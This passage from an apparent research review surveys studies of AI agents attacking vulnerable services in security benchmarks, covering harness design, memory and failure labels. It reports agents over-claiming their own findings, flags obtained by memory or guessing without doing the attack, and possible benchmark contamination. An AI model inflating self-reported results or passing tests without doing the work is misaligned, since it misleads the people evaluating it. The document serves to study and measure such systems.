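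Training a small model to recover from errors had a less certain effect. Wan trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 60 example runs and tested each version on 33 tasks. Three versions trained only on flawless examples solved 0, 0 and 5 tasks. Three others, for which some examples included an error and a recovery, solved 6, 6 and 2. Every success was on the same service, so the training didn't produce a general ability to recover.

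Wan also chose flaws for VAST that lend themselves to several steps, which favours difficult workflows. After the early runs, Wan withdrew seven of the 88 scenarios because a code audit showed that they didn't carry out the attacks they were supposed to simulate. In one, the server matched part of a command's text and returned proof of success without running the command. The withdrawals reduced the comparison of all versions from five flaws to four. Wan kept five other scenarios as simplified models, and these cover three of the four remaining flaws.

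Removing scenarios after seeing results can bias a study, but Wan says the audit judged the code independently of the models' scores. The 270-run prompt comparison is the strongest evidence because it took place after the audit and all its runs had the same turn limit.

None of the tests included Claude or GPT models. Wan also works at Scantist. According to Pulse 2.0's *Scantist*, an interview with one of the company's founders, Scantist sells a product for autonomous penetration testing. Because it sells specialised tools, the company has a commercial interest in the finding that general models fail until an expert explains the workflow, although VAST doesn't test Scantist's own product.

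### Checkpoints and exposure

VAST's guide shows that agents can complete a workflow once they know it, but not how far they got without the guide. Shao and colleagues recorded agents' progress within each run to find where they failed.

The main task, Controlled State Reuse, uses several small services in an isolated environment. The agent must find a configuration file containing a value generated for that run. It must then learn where the value will be needed, complete a sequence of required actions, and supply the value to obtain the final result. The three versions of the task differ only in the length of the sequence, which is 2, 8 or 20 actions.

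Each run has ten checkpoints, from finding the services to seeing the final result. A run gets credit for a checkpoint only if the evidence appears in the output the agent received, so trying the right command isn't enough. The agent has seen the exact value once it reaches the third checkpoint, and before then it has nothing to remember or reuse.

Reaching the point where the tested ability can first be used is called exposure. Because no run can succeed at this task without it, the success rate is a product:

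P(success) = P(exposure) × P(success after exposure)

Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of its first 15 runs. It had seen the value in only 6 of them, and it completed 5 of those 6:

6/15 × 5/6 = 5/15

Nine of the ten failures therefore happened before Flash had anything to reuse. In the six runs where it did have something to reuse, it succeeded five times, so the overall success rate of 33% is a poor measure of how well Flash remembers state. Six runs are a small sample, however, and five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

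Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the value and succeeded in all 15 runs, including the five with 20 intermediate actions. Flash saw it in one of five short runs, one of five medium runs and four of five long runs. This difference is probably chance, because the sequence of actions begins only after the agent has seen the value, so a longer sequence can't have helped Flash see it. With only one short run and one medium run in which Flash saw the value, there is too little data to show whether it forgets more over longer sequences.

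### A useful message and an empty one

Shao and colleagues first tried to test memory directly by giving the agent the value again shortly before it was needed. Only two of the five pairs of runs reached that point both with and without the reminder, and all four of those runs succeeded. Most failures had happened earlier, so the test showed almost nothing about memory.

The traces of several failed runs suggested a reason. Flash kept trying to log in through SSH, a remote-access service, even though it had no credentials. It never searched the web services, where it would have found the file.

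The researchers therefore wrote the agent a "rescue message" that listed which services used the web protocol and which used SSH. It didn't mention the file, the value or any credentials. As a control, they wrote a placebo message with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful information. Any difference between the two messages' effects would then come from the information, not the interruption.

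The researchers ran each generated task three times, once with the rescue message, once with the placebo and once with no message. All three runs contained the same hidden values, and both messages arrived after the agent's second completed command. The researchers used a five-task trial to help settle the design. They then fixed the method of analysis and ran 92 new tasks, each with eight intermediate actions.

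Technical faults cut short five placebo runs, which left 87 complete pairs. Flash saw the value in 83 runs with the rescue message (95.4%) and in 57 with the placebo (65.5%). The pairs divide as follows:

| | Placebo run saw the value | Placebo run did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue run saw the value | 54 | 29 |
| Rescue run did not | 3 | 1 |

The paired test, called McNemar's test, uses only the 32 pairs with different results. If the information had no effect, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour the placebo as the rescue message, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 29 to 3, in either direction, is

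p = 2 × (1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960) / 2^32 ≈ 0.0000026

The four numbers in brackets count the ways 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 32 pairs could favour the placebo. Such an uneven split is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance. The five missing runs could not change this conclusion, because the probability would have stayed at about 0.0000026 even if the agent had seen the value in all five.

The difference of 29.9 percentage points is the share of pairs that favoured the rescue message minus the share that favoured the placebo (29/87 − 3/87). *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses the same subtraction to study when help turns failures into successes and when it does harm, but there both versions of a run continue from the same saved state. Shao and colleagues compared runs that were separate from the start, so some pairs may differ because of ordinary variation. The three pairs that favoured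 the placebo therefore don't prove that the rescue message harmed those runs.

The gain was about 23 points compared with no message. Flash saw the value slightly less often with the placebo than with no message, so the empty message may have been a small distraction.

Once Flash had seen the value, it almost always finished the task (205 of 210 runs, or 97.6%). The rate was nearly the same with the rescue message (86 of 88), the placebo (56 of 57) and no message (63 of 65). Runs that found the value only because of the message evidently finished about as reliably as the others, so the high rate is probably not explained by unusually good runs being the ones that see the value without help.

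### A newer model with the opposite result

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash. They kept the 92 tasks, both messages, the order of runs and the limits unchanged, and fixed the analysis before seeing any results.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, rescue message | 83/87 (95.4%) | 72/91 (79.1%) |
| Saw the value, placebo | 57/87 (65.5%) | 90/91 (98.9%) |
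| Pairs favouring rescue / placebo | 29 / 3 | 1 / 19 |
| Completed the task, rescue message | 82/87 (94.3%) | 28/91 (30.8%) |
| Completed the task, placebo | 56/87 (64.4%) | 40/91 (44.0%) |
| Completed the task after seeing the value, all conditions | 205/210 (97.6%) | 90/249 (36.1%) |

The newer model hardly needed help finding the value, so the rescue message could bring almost no improvement, and it actually made the model less likely to find it. A split of 1 to 19 would occur by chance about once in 25,000 experiments. The study doesn't explain why correct information did harm. Perhaps the message distracted the agent from a search that was already going well.

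Final success was also lower with the rescue message, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). About two thirds of that difference comes from runs that didn't find the value. After exposure, 28 of 72 runs (39%) succeeded with the rescue message and 40 of 90 (44%) succeeded with the placebo.

The checkpoints show that, under the placebo, Gemini 3.7 Flash was better than its predecessor at the first part of the task, finding the value, but failed much more often in the second. It therefore completed fewer tasks, and the final score alone would make it look like a weaker model overall.

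The cause of these later failures is unknown. The agent may have forgotten the value, made an error in the eight intermediate actions, or not known where to use it. Shao and colleagues report no breakdown by later checkpoint that would distinguish these possibilities.

The harness's run limits could also have contributed to the failures. Each response could contain at most 1,024 tokens, and a run ended after 12 consecutive badly formatted responses. A model that writes more before acting could exceed the token limit. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

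Performance on the later part of the task also seems sensitive to small changes in the session. By subtraction from the published totals, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed about a quarter of its exposed runs when it received no message, compared with 44% after the placebo. This comparison was unplanned, but it is another reason not to treat 36.1% as a fixed measure of the model's memory.

### Three tasks that missed their target

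Shao and colleagues built three other families of tasks. None of them ended up testing what its designers had intended.

Delayed Secret Reuse was meant to test whether agents forget a secret over a longer workflow. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in four of five short runs and two of five long ones, but the long version also required it to find an additional route. It discovered the secret in all five long runs but found the route in only two, and in both of those it later used the secret correctly. The other three runs failed without finding the route, so they don't show whether the agent would have remembered the secret.

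In Strategy Recovery, the agent's preferred method sometimes stops working, with a clear or ambiguous error, and the agent must switch to a fallback of six ordered actions. Both Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs, so they can evidently recover in this simple setting. But because every agent solved the task, the results can't show which agent recovers better or what makes recovery difficult.

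Ambiguous-Outcome Adaptation gives the agent an unclear result. Trying again works in one version, while in the other the result stays unclear. The comparison requires the agent to repeat its first approach, but in 20 runs no agent reached a second unclear result. The agents generally switched to another approach immediately, so the two versions could not produce different behaviour.

The final scores did not show any of these three problems. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in eight of ten runs on the last task, but both failures happened before it had received any ambiguous result, so its score is not simply a measure of how it handles ambiguity.

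### Finding the state and using it

Both studies identify a failure by giving the agent something it may lack and checking whether success returns. VAST supplied a procedure, and Shao and colleagues supplied a clue about where to look. The household experiment described earlier used the same logic, and its agents improved after receiving a true description of their surroundings.

In VAST, the main obstacle was working out what the workflow required. DeepSeek's results fit this reading well, although they come from partly different flaws. It solved 78% of the bare flaws, none with the full workflow, and 83% of the tasks for which it had the guide. With the guide, it did about as well as without any workflow, so carrying the session state added little difficulty once it knew the procedure. The main obstacle for Gemini 2.5 Flash was also discovery, but it had to find a particular value rather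 than a procedure, and a clue about the services was enough.

Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest case of failure after discovery. It had the value in 249 runs but completed only 90 of them, so more help with finding the value could not have prevented the other 159 failures.

How a run ends is a poor guide to the kind of help it needs. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that analyse compiled programs, examined 852 failed runs. Half had exhausted their budget and a quarter had given up. The study then gave a larger budget to the Claude models, which usually ran out, and told the Codex agent, which usually gave up, to keep going. These changes turned only 10 to 15% of the failures into successes. An agent that runs out of budget may have used it on the wrong idea, just as VAST's agents sent hundreds of requests without working out the workflow.

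For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the more informative experiment would be to give the agent the value again just before it is needed, although that experiment failed with the model's predecessor. Almost every run now gets far enough to see the value, so there would be many more failures to explain. If the reminder restored success, the agent had lost the value after seeing it. If it didn't, the problem would lie in the intermediate actions, how the agent used the value, or the limits of the harness.

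## Comparisons of agent designs, memory and budgets

A test with one harness can't show whether failures like those of Gemini 3.7 Flash come from the model or from the harness, the software around it. To find out, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

Bouchari and colleagues did some of both on their 30 web challenges, taken from a set of 104 by the security company XBOW. XBOW publishes no official solutions, so the researchers first solved all 30 by hand, which let them check at which stage an agent went wrong.

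### Four systems with the same score

The simplest of the three designs has a single agent, the executor, which explores the site, devises an attack and carries it out. The second design adds an evaluator, which scores the executor's reason for each action and can send the action back at most three times. The evaluator sees each action in isolation, so it can't judge whether the run as a whole makes sense. The third design adds a planner, which surveys the site, names the likely flaw and writes a plan for the other two.

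All three designs have the same basic prompt, scratchpad, 50-step limit and two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python programs. The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.5.

| System | Model | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9/30 | not reported | not reported | $1.43 |
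| Executor | GPT-5 | 19/30 | 12/30 | 45/90 | $0.90 |
| Executor, evaluator | GPT-5 | 19/30 | 14/30 | 50/90 | $0.64 |
| Executor, evaluator, planner | GPT-5 | 19/30 | 16/30 | 53/90 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 19/30 | one run only | 19/30 | $1.26 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the same harness more than doubled the number of solved challenges. Adding parts to the harness around GPT-5 did not help the agent solve any further challenges, but it did make the agent more reliable. On the 19 challenges that each design solved at least once, the success rate per run rose from 79% (45 of 57) to 93% (53 of 57). The difference is eight runs on a small set of challenges, so chance could explain part of it.

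Claude Code solved 19 challenges with one attempt at each, while the other systems had three attempts, so the totals are not quite comparable. Its success rate in a single run was 63%, compared with 59% for the full design with GPT-5, and it might have solved more with further attempts. Its model and harness both differ from those of the other systems, so the result can't be credited to either one.

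Adding the evaluator and planner cut the average run from 32 steps to 24, but increased its duration from less than six minutes to 15. Most of the reduction in steps came from failed runs. Successful runs took about 11 steps in every design, while failed runs often used all 50 allowed steps with the executor alone and ended after about 40 with a planner. The 50-step limit probably prevented few successes, though some tasks, such as AISI's networks, need far larger budgets.

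The lone executor tended to drift into plausible but irrelevant ideas, which the paper calls "scholar-like enumeration". In one run, it established at step 9 that it could open other customers' receipts by changing the order number. It then tried six unrelated ideas before returning to the receipts and finding the flag at step 22. In another run, it found a way past a site's input filter at step 31 but spent much of its remaining budget searching image files for the flag.

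### What stopped the agents on the other 11 challenges

The planner identified the flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges. It therefore missed the flaw in seven of the 11 unsolved challenges, and the agents couldn't exploit the flaw it identified in the other four.

Three of those four were cross-site scripting challenges, in which an attacker gets a page to run a script in a visitor's browser. None of the systems had a browser, so they couldn't finish these challenges however well they reasoned. The run that ended among the image files was an attempt at one of these challenges. The agent may have strayed from the task because it couldn't use what it had found.

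That leaves at most one flaw that the agents recognised but failed to exploit because of some other problem in carrying out the attack. Yet Bouchari and colleagues also conclude that agents lose coherence in long, stateful interactions. They base this on blind SQL injection, where the attacker extracts a database's contents through many small clues, and on command injection, where the attacker makes the server run commands. In both, each request builds on earlier answers, and the researchers argue that the growing text crowds the context window and disrupts the agent's reasoning.

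The explanation is plausible, since accuracy in the running-total experiments also fell with length, but judging by the paper's own counts, it can account for little. The categories the paper lists as failing are cross-site scripting, blind SQL injection, command injection, business logic and race conditions, which together contain 11 challenges, the same number that went unsolved. If these are the same 11, the planner failed to recognise at least three of the four injection challenges, so the agents can't have failed those while carrying out a correct plan. The one remaining failure might be the race condition, because the three designs can't send requests in parallel.

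The conclusion about lost coherence is therefore based on very few cases, which the researchers read by hand. They didn't test whether the agent would succeed if they shortened the history or reminded it of earlier findings.

Unrecognised flaws were the larger problem. In the business logic challenges, much as in AnonVul, the agents searched for common technical faults and didn't work out how the application was supposed to behave. Better memory wouldn't help an agent that has never identified the rule being broken, and a browser would help only with the cross-site scripting challenges. The missing browser accounts for three of the 11 failures, which weakens the paper's suggestion that the shared score of 19 reflects fundamental limits in how language models reason about security.

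An agent with a better harness can solve many more of the challenges in the full XBOW set. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that their own agent, PentestGPT v2, solved up to 91% of the 104 challenges with Claude Opus 4.5. Four older agents with the same model solved between 51% and 60%. The 91% isn't directly comparable with 19 of 30, because Bouchari and colleagues chose their 30 challenges to cover many kinds of flaws, and that selection may be harder than the full set.

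### Changing the model, the harness or both

The older agents do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Deng and colleagues ran five of them on the same tasks, each with four models, and counted the best of three attempts. On the XBOW challenges, every agent scored between 6 and 15 percentage points higher with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o.

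The paper also reports that the designs' scores were closer together with a newer model. The best agent scored 44% higher than the worst with GPT-4o, but only 22.5% higher with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that older designs mostly compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. The choice of design evidently still matters with newer models, however, because the gap in percentage points shrank only from 12 (27% to 39%) to 9 (40% to 49%). It was 11 points when four of the agents later ran with GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, although those scores are averages instead of the best of three.

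PentestGPT v2 differs from the older agents in three main ways. It has 38 security tools with precise descriptions of their inputs and outputs. It estimates how hard each line of attack will be and abandons those that look hopeless. It also records logins, machines and other findings in a database outside the context window. The tools alone raised its score on the XBOW challenges from 54% to 68%, so a large part of its advantage does not come from tracking state.

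State matters more in longer tasks. Deng and colleagues read 200 failed runs of the older agents and attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to problems with planning or state. In 18% of all failures, the agent had lost information from earlier in the run, such as a login. Missing tools or knowledge caused most failures on the XBOW challenges, which typically take one to three steps. Problems with planning or state caused 79% of failures on a five-machine Windows network, where attacks take five to ten steps. Even PentestGPT v2 has clear limits on such tasks, and it also failed on AgentCyberRange's company wiki network.

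In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested six existing systems on 120 vulnerable applications, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. They then changed the harness and the model separately, first running Sonnet 4.5 in another agent, OpenInterpreter, and then running Claude Code with OpenAI's o4-mini. Neither combination got as far as confirming a specific exploitable weakness on any task.

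The original score therefore can't be divided into separate shares for the model and the harness. The changed systems sometimes stopped and waited for a person to decide the next step, so some of the collapse may come from a poor fit between model and harness rather than a lack of security skill.

Fit can even reverse the ranking of harnesses. In *Shell or Nothing* (2025), Mai, Chen and colleagues ran three agents on 33 capture-the-flag tasks from Auto-Pen-Bench, with five attempts per task. The agents were their own TermiAgent, an older multi-agent system called VulnBot, and the simple agent that comes with the benchmark. The table shows how many tasks each combination solved at least once.

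| Harness | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own agent | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| TermiAgent | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| VulnBot | 7 | 9 | 3 |

TermiAgent solved five times as many tasks as the benchmark's own agent with Qwen3-30B, but half as many with GPT-5. VulnBot did poorly with GPT-5 partly because the model wrote longer, more complex commands that VulnBot couldn't process. Anyone who tested GPT-5 only in VulnBot would have badly underestimated it.

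Mai and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had seen the benchmark's official solutions during training. Those solutions use the benchmark's own agent harness, which might explain why GPT-5 did so well in that harness but not in the others. If so, its result of 22 overstates its ability, but the other two models' results still show that the benefit of a harness depends on the model.

### Memory within a session

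TermiAgent is designed to stop agents from losing relevant facts in a long history. Its harness stores findings in a tree that branches from each machine to its services, and from each service to the possible ways in. When the model chooses its next action, the harness shows it only the findings on the branch it is working on, with a summary for planning and more detail for writing a command.

Mai and colleagues tested this memory on 230 simulated machines. The agent had to gain command-line access to each one, and most ran one to seven harmless services alongside the vulnerable one. With Qwen3-30B, TermiAgent succeeded on 118 machines in at least one of five attempts. It succeeded on only 39 when the researchers gave the model the entire tree at every step and kept the model, the machines and the number of attempts the same.

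The full record contained every fact, so the agent did worse because the relevant facts were hard to find among the irrelevant ones. The largest loss, nearly 20 machines, occurred where each machine ran eight services. For comparison, removing TermiAgent's library of ready-made attack programs reduced the total from 118 to 83.

This is strong evidence that selecting from the record helped this model, but a stronger model might handle the full tree better. The test also didn't include an ordinary summary, which might have worked as well as the tree. Results in this harness also don't follow the models' general ability. A Qwen model with four billion parameters succeeded on 137 machines, while GPT-5 succeeded on 91. Refusals can't explain the difference, since GPT-5 refused in only 11 of 1,150 attempts.

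A study of handover notes, *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* (Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It tested a harness in which agents work in shifts. A shift ends when the agent requests a handover or the context exceeds 30,000 tokens. A separate agent then condenses the session into a note covering the current position, open connections, the map of the network and the approaches already tried. A fresh agent continues with only the original instructions and the notes from all earlier shifts.

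The version without notes used the same model (GPT-5.1 Codex mini), prompts and 220-step limit. Each version attempted 11 challenges twice.

| Measure | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 6/22 | 8/22 |
| Challenges solved at least once | 5/11 | 5/11 |
| Average steps in successful runs | 82 | 102 |
| Average cost per successful run | $0.27 | $0.37 |
| Average cost per failed run | $1.31 | $0.86 |

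Two extra successes in 22 runs could easily be chance, and Vangeli and colleagues call the results preliminary. The notes cut the overall cost by 32%, but only because failed runs became cheaper. Successful runs took longer, which the researchers attribute to each new agent having to reorient itself because details were missing from the notes.

The model may also not have needed the notes much. Its context window holds 400,000 tokens, more than 13 times the threshold for a handover, which the researchers set low to observe handovers. Notes might help more in sessions that fill the window. The researchers also didn't compare the notes with an ordinary summary, so the results don't show whether notes written specifically for security work are better.

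Wang and colleagues went further by moving the session record and much of the planning out of the language model. In their system, CheckMate, conventional planning software keeps a list of established facts. Each possible action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects that change the list. The model chooses among the available actions, carries one out and translates the result into new facts.

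In the fictional web shop, such software would stop offering the discount once the list no longer contained an open draft, but the model would first have to detect that the draft was gone. Although planning software can preserve facts and apply them consistently, it can't recover a fact that was never added to the list.

Wang and colleagues compared CheckMate with Claude Code, using the same model, on 20 tasks that both systems could solve. CheckMate succeeded in all three attempts on every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of them. CheckMate also cost about half as much. The comparison measures the systems' reliability on tasks both could solve, and does not show how they compare on harder ones. CheckMate also had a library of predefined tool commands, which may account for part of its advantage.

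A separate test made a smaller change. Claude Code kept its plan in a structured file, which it updated after every command, instead of in its usual to-do list. The median cost fell from $1.43 to $1.11 and the median time from 12.7 to 10.6 minutes, but the costs and times of the two versions overlapped considerably, so the benefit of the file is uncertain.

### Memory from earlier tasks

Other kinds of memory carry experience from one task to the next. Hwang and colleagues studied tool-graph memory, which records the order of an agent's tool calls in earlier successful runs and uses this to suggest the next tool. An agent can't use it to check whether a particular draft is still open, but could in principle learn from it the order of steps a service requires.

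ToolNet and H-EPM were each tested with nine open models on ToolSandbox and the Berkeley multi-turn tasks, giving 18 comparisons for each method. Each comparison kept the model and tasks the same and ran every version of the agent three times. ToolNet shows the agent only the tools that have previously followed the one it just used. It significantly lowered the score in 12 comparisons and significantly raised it in none. H-EPM leaves all tools available, suggests two of them and lets the agent summarise its progress. It significantly raised the score in only four comparisons.

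Hwang and colleagues changed only H-EPM's suggestions to find out where its gains came from. The table shows the ToolSandbox scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Mistral Small 3.2 24B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| H-EPM | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| H-EPM, random suggestions | 0.571 | 0.663 | 0.553 |
| H-EPM, no suggestions | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
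| H-EPM, correct suggestions | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
| No memory, one added instruction | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.621 |

Removing the suggestions hardly changed Mistral's score and raised the other two models' scores. The instruction in the last row told the agent not to give up before trying the available tools. It did about as well as H-EPM for Mistral and better for the other two models, with almost no extra model calls. On ToolSandbox, H-EPM used 2.7 times as many calls as the version without memory. H-EPM's gains therefore probably came from agents making more attempts, not from what they remembered.

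Many runs failed even when the suggested next tool was always correct. Only 4% of these failures came from choosing the wrong tool. In the rest, the agent gave up without calling a tool it needed, called one before its prerequisites were met, or supplied wrong arguments. Handling a stateful service evidently takes much more than knowing which tool comes next.

Written advice worked better than the graph. Hwang and colleagues had each model draw lessons from summaries of earlier runs, including failed ones, and added the most relevant lessons to its prompt. This took few extra model calls. It improved the score significantly in nine of the 18 comparisons and lowered it significantly in one. On ToolSandbox, GPT-4.1 gained only about 0.005 and GPT-5.1 about 0.001.

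The advice could also make an agent less consistent. With it, gpt-oss-120b solved 69.4% of the Berkeley tasks in at least one of three runs, up from 55.6%, but the share it solved in all three fell from 43.1% to 23.1%.

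## What traces of agents' decisions show

A solve rate can show that a new harness helped an agent, but not which of the agent's decisions improved. To find out, researchers score the trace, the full record of a run. They give partial credit for the checkpoints an agent reached, or they label the mistake that caused a failed run. Reading one long trace can take an expert hours, so a judge model usually does most of the scoring and labeling.

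### Tasks lengthened in controlled stages

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in stages and labels agents' failures. It measures a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 in a web shop needs only eight actions, so an agent that takes 50 is being inefficient on a short task.

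HORIZON covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. For websites and robots, the researchers combined several independent tasks into one. For operating systems and databases, they inserted steps that no agent can skip, such as permission checks or filters. They built all the website and operating-system tasks from ones GPT-5-mini had already solved. This ensures the short versions are solvable, but it favours GPT-5-mini over the other model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.

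The two models succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 runs. In each domain, the success rate held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few additions on websites, later for operating systems and databases, and almost at once for the robots.

| Length of the robot task | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
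| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If the second level combines two tasks that each succeed 92.6% of the time, independent errors would still leave a success rate of 86%, so they can't explain the fall to 40.7%. However, the agent writes its whole plan before the robot moves, so it can't see a mistake and correct it. The robot results therefore measure planning in advance and give little evidence of how agents track a changing state. They also rest on few runs, since the percentages are consistent with 27 runs per level.

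The two models' scores converged on the longer tasks in the other three domains. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models alone won't solve the problem. But any two models must score close together once both are near zero, and neither of these models was the strongest available even in 2025.

### Seven labels for a failed run

A judge model gave HORIZON's failed runs labels from the following list.

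| Label | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings changed or an action failed, and the agent didn't cope with it or notice it |
| Instruction | The task was unclear, or the agent followed only part of it |
| False assumption | The agent treated something unchecked as a fact |
| Planning error | The agent chose the wrong steps or the wrong order |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignored a requirement that was still in its context window |
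| History error accumulation | Later steps built on an earlier mistake |
| Memory limitation | Information had dropped out of the context window or a summary |

Planning errors were the most common cause of failure for both models, accounting for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitations came second for GPT-5-mini, at 18.3%, but accounted for only 2.2% of Claude's failures. Claude more often missed or mishandled changes in the environment (32.5%). With the robots, 94.9% of failures were planning errors, but the plans were written in advance, so almost any failure would be a planning error.

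The HORIZON paper acknowledges that several labels can fit one run. For example, an agent in the fictional web shop that keeps sending requests to a cancelled draft has missed a change in the environment, assumed that the draft is still open and built on an earlier mistake. The paper gives each of its example traces the label closest to the turning point. That label shows where the run went off course but may leave out what led to it.

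This may explain why the judge found history error accumulation in only 0.1% of the operating-system failures, about one run, and nowhere else. Yet in the running-total experiments, earlier mistakes clearly made later ones more likely, and Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents often relied on a false record of success. Such failures probably occur in HORIZON too, but under other labels.

The paper concludes that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but its published breakdowns are by domain and model, not by length, so they don't show this. The main text attributes 27.5% of failures to memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions combined, while the appendix's figures for the two models imply about 15%. One caption also gives the same counts but names two older models. In every version, more than half of the failures are labeled as planning failures,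 but the smaller shares are uncertain.

### Partial credit on practice machines

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints to compare agents that rarely finish a security challenge. Its benchmark, DeepRed, has ten practice machines with published solutions. The researchers divided each solution into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining initial access. An agent earns credit for reaching a checkpoint, whichever tool it used.

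In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag on any of the ten machines. The main comparison gave partial credit for checkpoints, and its ten models reached between 5% and 35% of them, averaged over three runs per machine. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, at 35%, and the next four models scored between 20% and 22%. The study excluded expensive models, so these scores don't measure the best agents available.

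Each checkpoint counts equally, but early ones, such as identifying a service, are probably easier, so an agent that scores 35% hasn't necessarily overcome a third of the difficulty. The checkpoints also follow a single route, so an agent that found another valid route would lose credit. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case in the traces they read.

Each run could last 60 steps, but agents made most of their progress in the first 20. Later they often repeated failing commands or started over, and some searched for the flag before they had the administrator rights they needed. Their own machine kept files throughout the run, but they seldom saved intermediate results, so they redid many steps.

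This looks like lost session state, but an agent that has run out of ideas may behave similarly, as the aimless enumeration described earlier shows. The study gives no counts for these behaviours.

### Choosing among 40 services

DeepRed gives the agent a specific machine to attack. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) puts 40 vulnerable web services on one machine, and the agents have to find out which they can exploit. The harness scans the machine, queues every service it finds and sends agents to several at a time. Each agent has a small budget and passes its findings to a successor. After three agents have failed on a service, a critic model can suggest a change of direction. The agents therefore have more influence over how long they pursue a service than over where they start.

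| Model | Correct flags / flags submitted | Services explored |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11/13 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8/8 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7/7 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7/8 | 31 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5/7 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5/7 | 29 |

Gemini's lead of three or four flags could be due to chance. The paper also reports that Gemini solved 64.5% of the services it explored, but 11 of 40 is 27.5%.

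Agents generally probed many services at first and then concentrated on fewer. Gemini made progress on many services in parallel, while DeepSeek pursued a small number in depth. These descriptions are based on levels that the agents assigned to their own findings, from identifying a service (level 0) to demonstrating damage (level 4). Rani and colleagues report no human check of these levels. GPT-5.2 was among the models that claimed level 4 most often, but it found only seven correct flags. It recorded 1,569 findings, while DeepSeek recorded 120 and found eight correct flags.

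To study when agents abandon a service, the researchers varied each agent's budget and how many agents could work on the service in turn.

| Model | Agents allowed per service | Average used, solved | Average used, abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
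| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The harness used nearly all the agents it was allowed before it stopped working on a service, both when the limit was four and when it was ten, where it used eight or nine. The limit therefore largely determined when agents left a service, and they showed little sign of recognising a dead end.

The paper concludes that success depends on sustained reasoning by one or two agents and that adding more seldom helps. The harness causes part of this pattern, because it stops sending agents once it counts a service as solved. It is also unclear what "solved" means here, since GPT-5.2 solved 22 to 25 services in this experiment but got seven correct flags in the main one.

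Persistence did lead to success on one service. Five agents failed, each narrowing down how the service filtered its input, and the sixth obtained the flag by following a suggestion the critic had made to the fifth. The six agents cost about $4 together. The critic labeled the sixth agent's flag as fabricated even after the service had accepted it.

The paper describes its 40 services as stateless, so they mainly test search and persistence. Two additional scenarios, with five flags in total, depend more on state because the agent must take over a public service before it can reach a hidden one behind it. All six models obtained at least one of these flags, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro obtained two, and none obtained more. Most of the remaining flags required agents to explore the internal network from their first foothold.

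### How agents obtained their flags

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of 1,056 correct flags to measure how often agents get a flag without carrying out the attack. The flags came from six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which each attempted 240 challenges once, with a budget of $3 per attempt. The challenges came from Cybench and three similar collections: Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF and CTFTiny.

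The researchers put each run's actions and results in order, then located the first action that exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the target revealed the flag after the exploit, they counted the solution as genuine. If the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, people decided whether the agent had worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
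|---|---|---|
| Attack carried out on the target | about 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Visible without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

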